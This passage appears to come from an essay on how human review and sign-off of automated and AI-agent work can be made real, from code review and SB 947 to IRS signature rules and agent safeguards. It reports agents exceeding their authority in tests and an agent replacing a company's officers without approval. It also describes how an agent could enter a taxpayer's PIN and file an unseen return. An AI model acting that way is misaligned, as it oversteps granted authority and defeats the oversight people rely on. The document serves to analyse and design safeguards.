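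The study doesn't show that human review is useless, though. Automated review spread at the same time and may have caught what people used to catch. He and colleagues point out that reverts are a crude measure, which misses outages, unnoticed defects, and code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The company may also have given AI the safer changes. And a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing to object to. A count of silent approvals doesn't separate careful reviews from careless ones, and anyone who later relies on an approval can't tell which kind it was.

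Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the typical rate was about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. By June 2026, people wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had per thousand lines in early 2024. The figure for other code was 46%, so reviewers were paying less attention to all code.

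In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviews found it no easier to keep up. The paper also quotes the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that humans must not review the code. Under this rule, nobody at StrongDM approves code they were supposed to read and didn't, though many engineers would find the rule reckless.

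### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

If people are poor at catching a machine's errors, a law that requires them to do so could do harm. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A government wants to use software for decisions where mistakes are serious, such as whether to keep someone in jail before trial.
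2. Critics object that the software is unreliable or unfair. A policy answers them by requiring an official to oversee each decision.
3. Officials mostly can't do this. They follow bad advice, and when they depart from the advice they often do so for the wrong reasons.
4. The policy therefore protects nobody, but it lets the government use software it would otherwise have had to reject, and gives it an official to blame when something goes wrong.

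The last step resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green's main concern is that the promise of a human check lets an agency avoid asking whether it should use the software at all. He would require the agency, before using the software, to justify it publicly and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it.

One reply is that a signature still has some value when the review behind it is poor, because it tells an outsider whom to question. Cox could expose GMAC because the affidavits carried Stephan's name and the court's rules let him question Stephan under oath. If a computer had generated 10,000 unsigned statements a month, Cox would first have had to find out who ran it. In the Cigna case, investigators could likewise count decisions by the doctor's name on them.

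A signature may also make people more careful. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society, that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their decisions. An experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) supports this. Students monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes, and they made fewer errors if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

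But those students had the time and information to check the aid. Stephan was also formally accountable, and that changed nothing until a volunteer lawyer happened to question him. Lawyers have kept signing filings that contain invented citations, despite fines and public embarrassment. Deterrence works badly when signers expect nobody to look, and worse when their employer sets a pace too fast for checking.

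The reply therefore justifies naming a person, but it doesn't answer Green's objection. An agency can't defend unreliable software by pointing to the official who signs, unless it has tested whether officials in that job catch the errors. Such tests aren't hard to design, since Dratsch's study used only 27 readers and 50 images.

### California's rule for dismissals

Some lawmakers have tried to require a real review, not just a signature. California's SB 947 applies to employers who use software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)), and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

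According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. If it relies on one "primarily", it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive a written notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, with contact details for someone who can explain more.

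SB 947's review requirement is stronger than a right to override, because the employer can't lawfully go ahead if the reviewer does nothing. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that a lawyer for Amazon wrote in 2018 that its system generated warnings and dismissals for warehouse workers "without input from supervisors", and that the company answered critics by saying supervisors could override it. With such a system, the decision stands if the supervisor does nothing.

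The act's weakness is that a reviewer may corroborate the output with "data that was collected or used to produce" it. The reviewer may also use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. The law firm CDF Labor Law, in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), tells employers that a manager will need to go through the evaluations, files and interviews. That is good advice, but the act lists them only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

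The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score how safely people drove. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. Suppose such a system recommends dismissing a driver for 12 incidents of following too closely. A reviewer who opens the data will find 12 incidents, each with a distance and a time, and can truthfully report that they match the recommendation. To learn that other cars had pulled in front of the van, the reviewer would have to watch the video or ask the driver.

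The version that the committee considered in June would have made this harder:

| | June 2026 version | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer must do | Conduct an "independent investigation" | Corroborate the decision, if need be from the system's own data |
| What the worker can obtain | A copy of their data, the system's output, any other information used and the vendor's name | A "meaningful, objective description" of their own data |
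| Who is covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |

Business groups had opposed the June version as costly and likely to expose even small firms to lawsuits. Investigating every warning would be expensive, but the legislature could have kept the investigation for dismissals and allowed the lighter check for written warnings, because a mistaken warning is much easier to correct.

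### Can anyone verify that a review took place?

SB 947 makes enforcement easier by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer. Once the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has shown that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no record of the review will struggle to prove either. But the act doesn't specify what record to keep, how long a review should take or what training the reviewer needs.

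The civil penalty is $500 for each violation. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $10. An employer that considered only the penalty would therefore save money by skipping reviews, unless it expected to be penalized for more than one in 50 of those it skipped. A court can also award damages and legal fees, which increases the risk. But employees can't bring these cases themselves and must persuade an official to act.

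Records of how long a reviewer spent on a file are useful mainly for proving that a review did not happen. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's average was strong evidence that its reviewers weren't reading the files. A file open on the screen for ten minutes proves much less, since the reviewer may have been away. Records of how often a reviewer disagrees with the system can also help. If tests show that a system is wrong in 3% of cases and a reviewer has approved 1,000 of its recommendations in a row, the reviewer has probably missed about 30 errors. This is strong evidence about the reviewer, but it doesn't show whether a particular dismissed driver's case was among the 30.

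Other rules instead set requirements for the reviewer. California's privacy regulator, whose rules SB 947 leaves in place, counts a person as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An investigator can check the person's authority and training from documents, but whether they analysed the output is still just as hard to observe. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 generally calls for two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers are better than one, but the second adds less if both see the same suggested match first.

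A simpler approach is to limit how much one person may sign. In the 1980s, American newspapers reported that some laboratories were paying technicians by the slide to look for cervical cancer, and that overworked technicians were missing it. Congress responded with a law in 1988. Federal rules now let a technician examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows almost five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also have a qualified person re-examine at least 10% of the slides that technicians judged normal.

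An inspector can check whether a technician kept to the legal limit of 100 cervical slides a day by comparing the number of slides with the hours worked. The limit can't make the technician concentrate, but the second examination gives some idea of how many cancers the first one missed. No such limit applies to insurers' doctors or to the managers who will corroborate dismissals under SB 947. A reviewer who signed off 200 decisions a day would be at twice the technician's legal maximum.

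## What may an AI agent prepare, and how should the human act be recorded?

A daily limit on slides gives a laboratory technician time to look at each one. Someone who signs an AI agent's work needs time to check it too, and also needs the agent to stop before the signature and point out whatever only the signer can check. Tax returns are a good example because people already have agents prepare them and the IRS, the US tax agency, has detailed rules about signing.

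Suppose a nurse with a salary, some bank interest and a few thousand dollars in cash from teaching first-aid classes asks an agent to do her federal tax return. *Perplexity Launches AI Agent That Drafts Tax Returns* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes one such product, which reviews uploaded documents, asks follow-up questions and drafts a return on official forms. PYMNTS also mentions a test by the tax software seller TaxSlayer, in which four chatbots had all the necessary forms for eight fictional taxpayers but got the refund or the amount owed wrong by more than $2,000 on average. Products built for tax work may do much better, but the nurse is still responsible for what she files, as Quartz warned people who take tax advice from chatbots.

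### Where preparing ends

| Step | What the agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collects her wage statement, bank forms and last year's return | It misses the cash, which left no document |
| Draft | Fills in the form and works out the tax | It applies the wrong rule |
| Check | Compares the return with the documents | It repeats its own mistake |
| Recommend | Suggests claiming a deduction for a home office | She accepts without knowing the conditions |
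| Fill in the signature block | Adds her name, the date and a proposed PIN | The return looks signed before she has seen it |
| Affix the signature | Enters the PIN to sign the return | She declares that she examined a return she never saw |

The first five steps are preparation, which ends just before the act that entitles other people to rely on the document. Filling in the signature block comes close to that act, but the IRS treats it as preparation when a tax professional does it. The professional may enter a client's PIN in the electronic return before the client has signed anything, but may not send the return until the client signs a separate authorisation.

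The agent can still greatly influence the result without signing. If it never asks about cash income, the nurse will see a return that matches every document in the folder, and she may not notice that any cash income is missing.

### What the IRS requires of the taxpayer

The PIN that signs an electronic return is any five digits except all zeros. The nurse can type it herself after reviewing the completed return. To verify her identity, she also gives the income figure or PIN from her previous year's return.

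She can also use an authorised e-file provider, such as a tax preparer's office. The provider or its software may then choose and enter her PIN, but she must sign a form that the IRS's *Form 8879* (2012) describes as both a declaration and a signature authorisation. The form repeats her adjusted gross income, total tax, tax withheld, refund and amount owed. She must review the return, check that these figures match it, and then sign and date the form. The provider must keep the form for three years.

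The digits of a PIN prove very little, since the IRS lets a provider assign the same PIN to several clients. It matters that the taxpayer typed the PIN or signed the form after seeing the return. As a sensible exception, a taxpayer who brings in a return they completed themselves may sign the form without reviewing the electronic copy, but the provider can use that authorisation only if the copy agrees with the original.

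The provider also signs the form and may use a rubber stamp or a computer program, but remains personally responsible. The IRS doesn't allow the taxpayer these options, and the taxpayer must sign by hand or electronically.

### What goes wrong if the agent enters the PIN?

Suppose the nurse uses ordinary tax software at home and lets the agent control her browser. The agent has last year's return, so it has the income figure that is supposed to verify her identity. It could make up five digits and file the return, and the IRS probably couldn't tell that she hadn't done it herself.

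If she never saw the return, her declaration that she examined it is false, and the cash income is probably missing. Courts also generally treat a return that the taxpayer didn't sign as no return at all, so late-filing penalties could build up and the usual three-year limit on assessing more tax might never start to run. She could argue that she had authorised the agent to sign, or that she accepted the signature afterwards, but a court might not agree.

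If the nurse read the return and then told the agent to enter the PIN, the declaration is true and a court might well accept the signature as hers. But the IRS's signing instructions don't mention AI agents, and they strictly limit when one person may sign for another. A husband, for example, may not choose and enter a PIN for his absent wife. The agent should therefore stop at the PIN, let the nurse type it, and then send the return.

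Before she types it, she should see the whole return, a short list of what the agent assumed, and a direct question about any income that isn't in the documents. The IRS requires her to review the return but doesn't require the list or the question.

### One return or every return

If the nurse tells the agent to file a return she has just read, the agent only carries out her decision when it enters the five digits, as an aide does with the president's autopen. It would enter the same digits if she told it to file her taxes every spring, but she can't have examined next year's return, because it doesn't exist yet.

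A standing instruction is enough for consent, as with the car maker's automatic orders for brake pads. But if she leaves a standing instruction to declare "I have examined this return", the declaration is false every year that she doesn't examine it.

Even an instruction about one return can go out of date. The IRS requires a new signature if, after the taxpayer signs, total or adjusted gross income changes by more than $50, or the tax, withholding, refund or amount owed changes by more than $14. If the agent later finds a bank form showing $30 of interest, it can usually correct the return and file it, but if the form shows $80, the taxpayer has to sign again. Agents that prepare other documents could use similar limits, so that a person's approval covers a particular document and trivial corrections to it.

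### Four ways to record a human act

Regulators, companies and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to keep a person's part in an agent's work real. They prove different things:

| Safeguard | Who was it? | Did they have or give authority? | Was a person there at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature under the FDA's rules | Yes | Partly, through checks on who may sign | Yes, unless the owner shared the password |
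| Fresh confirmation | Only if the service checks who answered | Yes, for that step | Yes, if the agent can't answer for them |
| Signed mandate | Yes, for the person who granted it | Yes, within its limits | No |
| Independent evidence | No | Only that the required conditions were met | No |

None of them proves that the person used any judgement.

### Signatures that state their meaning

The FDA's 21 CFR Part 11 has set rules since 1997 for electronic signatures on records the agency requires, such as a drug factory's record of how it made a batch of tablets. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The company must also link the signature to the record so that nobody can easily copy the signature to another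 record.

Each signature belongs to one person, and only that person may use it. A signature that doesn't rely on a fingerprint or other biometric needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password. Someone who signs several records in one sitting must use all the components for the first, but may sign the rest with just one that only they can use. Companies must design the system so that nobody can misuse a colleague's signature without an accomplice. They must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions under their signatures.

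A quality manager who gave an agent her password would therefore break the rules, even if she agreed with everything it signed. The agent could still assemble the batch record and flag unusual readings for her.

Other fields should copy the requirement that signers state what their signature means. A manager who has signed under the word "review" can't claim later that she was only acknowledging receipt. But she could still use her password to sign 200 records in an afternoon without opening any of them. The time stamps might expose her, much as Cigna's records exposed its doctors, but only if someone checked them.

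### Asking again before an important step

In *Know Your Agent* (2026), Tom Loosemore, who advises public services, recommends a fresh "are you sure?" before an agent does anything unusual or irreversible, along with spending caps, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. He warns organisations that a valid login shows control of an account but doesn't show that a human acted. A confirmation box in a browser that the agent controls is therefore poor evidence that a person was present. The question should go to something the agent can't operate, such as the user's phone. The briefing reports no test of the whole scheme, and Loosemore doesn't know whether the approach used for payments will work for benefits or health care.

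In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), agents exceeded their authority less often when a confirmation policy told them when to pause for approval, for example before a purchase. The tests used realistic workplace software and deliberately ambiguous instructions. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The tests were unusually hard, so everyday rates should be lower. They do not show that people give approval wisely.

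People may give approval carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. The agent asked for permission before running commands, and once per session the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

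An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for the automated check, and the testers were not risking their own code, but the results cast serious doubt on treating a click on "approve" as a safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

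In ordinary use, people approved 97% of these permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting. Some may have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, not because they had spotted a danger. Even so, people seem to think more about a plan than about each request in a long series.

The timing of confirmation also matters, because an early error can spoil everything after it and force the user to start again. *When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp, 2025) compared confirmation only at the end of a task with confirmation at points chosen by a model of how long errors take to find and fix. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, which reduced task time by 13.54%. These results show that intermediate checks are more convenient, but not that they improve users' judgement.

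The nurse's agent should therefore ask her about her filing status and sources of income before drafting the return, because many later figures depend on them. It can import a bank form without asking. She then needs to review the whole return once, carefully, before she signs.

### Signed limits on what an agent may do

A mandate records an agent's permissions in advance, in a form that other software can check. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a digitally signed mandate that names the person granting authority, the agent, the actions it may take, any limits on them and an expiry date. Each action falls into one of three classes: the agent may perform it automatically, must get a person's confirmation, or may not perform it.

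For the tax return, the nurse might let the agent read her bank forms automatically, require confirmation before it sends anything, and forbid it to change the account that receives her refund. A separate program would check every action against the mandate and block anything it didn't allow. This program would not use a language model, so nobody could get around it with a persuasive prompt. The nurse could revoke the mandate at any time. The agent could pass some of its permissions to another agent, but couldn't let that agent do automatically what requires confirmation under the mandate.

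When an action needed confirmation, she would see the relevant clause beside it, which is a better basis for a decision than a bare request to continue. But if she had put signing the return in the automatic class, the mandate would be excellent proof of her standing instruction without making her declaration true.

Racioppi concedes that the limits constrain "authority, not judgment". The system is still being built and has no test results. The planned measurements include how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the process.

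### Evidence from someone other than the agent

A mandate can limit what an agent does, but not check whether the facts behind an action are right. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, would have outside sources confirm them. It works as follows:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do and receives a unique number for that action.
2. It collects signed statements from independent sources. To prescribe a controlled drug, it would need them from the patient-record system, a drug-interaction checker and a register of prescribing licences.
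3. A separate program checks that each statement is genuine, in date and tied to that number.
4. The program applies a fixed rule and allows the action only if every condition is met.

The agent can't invent a clear result from the interaction checker, because it can't produce the checker's signature. It also can't reuse last month's result for a new prescription.

Tax filing already has a simpler version of this. An e-file provider may not file a return until it has the employer's wage statement or, if the taxpayer can't get a correct one, a substitute form that the taxpayer completes. If employers signed these statements digitally, an agent could not alter the nurse's salary unnoticed. But no outside source has a record of the cash from her first-aid classes, so the agent has to ask her about it.

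Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a source can sign a false statement and that an agent can meet every condition for an action its user never wanted. The paper presents a working prototype but no test results. The time needed to collect the statements is reasonable for a controlled drug but excessive for an order of printer paper.

All these safeguards work better with a good record, as the e-signature company Docusign argued in a 2026 paper for NASS, the association of the American state officials who keep company registers. The paper describes a business owner who finds that an agent has replaced her company's officers without her approval. Docusign wants states to require a log of what the agent relied on, what it filed and who approved it, at least for high-risk filings. Docusign sells products for managing agreements, and the paper gives no test results for the log, but the example is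 persuasive because without a log the owner and the registry would have to reconstruct the change from memory.

### The case for asking less

Asking people to confirm too many actions can lead them to switch off the requests, including the few that matter. In June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had created rules that let certain commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

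The rules can also burden disabled people. Someone with a severe tremor may rely on an agent because typing is hard, and a code sent to a second device at every step could make the agent useless. A blind user may need the agent to read the return aloud and enter the PIN when told to, which makes the agent closer to a pen than to a representative. The IRS could accept a recorded spoken declaration followed by the agent's keystrokes, which would be at least as good evidence as a five-digit PIN typed by the user.

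Loosemore points out that carers and solicitors already act for people who can't manage a service alone. Tax regulations also let someone with a power of attorney sign a return for a taxpayer who can't sign because of illness or injury. But a taxpayer who understands the return and only has trouble with the keyboard loses independence if they have to rely on someone else.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue more broadly that websites should not be free to veto agents as they please. They think a user who may do something in an account by hand should be able to have an agent do it, provided the permission is limited and revocable and the agent meets security and record-keeping standards. They support this with an economic model and simulations, not a trial. The argument is strong for comparing prices or booking a train, but it doesn't cover a declaration that the user has examined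 something.

### Five questions to ask about an act

The following questions can help decide what to leave to an agent:

1. **Does the act report a fact about a person, such as "I saw" or "I have examined"?** If so, it must be true of that person, and that person must make the statement. The agent may only prepare it.
2. **Does a law or professional rule reserve it for people?** If so, a person must perform it until the rule changes.
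3. **Does it need discretion?** If so, a person should decide the case, or set criteria clear enough for the agent to apply.
4. **Can someone easily undo it?** If so, a standing instruction may be enough. Otherwise, the agent should get specific approval each time.
5. **Who answers for a mistake?** If nobody can explain it and put it right, the agent should not act at all.

| Act | Personal fact? | Reserved by rule? | Discretion? | Easy to undo? | Who answers? | What the agent may do |
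|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order chairs within a budget | No | No | Little | Usually | The buyer | Order under a standing instruction |
| Request more time to file a tax return | No | No | Little | Little to undo | The taxpayer | File under a standing instruction |
| Change a company's registered officers | Usually not | Varies by state | The company must decide first | Not always | The person filing | File after specific approval |
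| Sign a tax return | Yes | Yes | Some | Partly, by amending it | The taxpayer | Prepare it, then send it once signed |
| Swear to having seen a crash | Yes | Yes | No | No | The witness | Organise the documents |
| Sign off a Linux kernel patch | Yes | Yes | Some | The code, but not a licence breach | The developer | Write and test the patch |
| Seal drawings for a footbridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not once built | The engineer and the firm | Calculate and draw under direction |
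| Renew a blood-pressure prescription | No | Yes, unless waived | Depends on the patient | Not after harm | Unsettled for software | Ask the questions, and renew only under a waiver |
| Notarise a power of attorney | Yes | Yes | Some | Not after a sale | The notary | Check identity and keep the record |
| Refuse a disability claim that fits no published rule | No | Yes, in Australia | Yes | Only on review | The agency | Summarise the file |

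A small change can move an act to a different row. The IRS doesn't require a signature on a request for more time to file, so the nurse's agent could send the request every April without asking her. But if she also wants to pay by bank withdrawal and have an e-file provider enter her PIN, she must sign an authorisation.

When a document combines several acts, it is better to ask the questions about each one separately. The nurse who files her return may also agree to a payment from her bank account. An agent could make that payment under a standing instruction with a limit of, say, $500, but she still has to read the return and sign the declaration herself.
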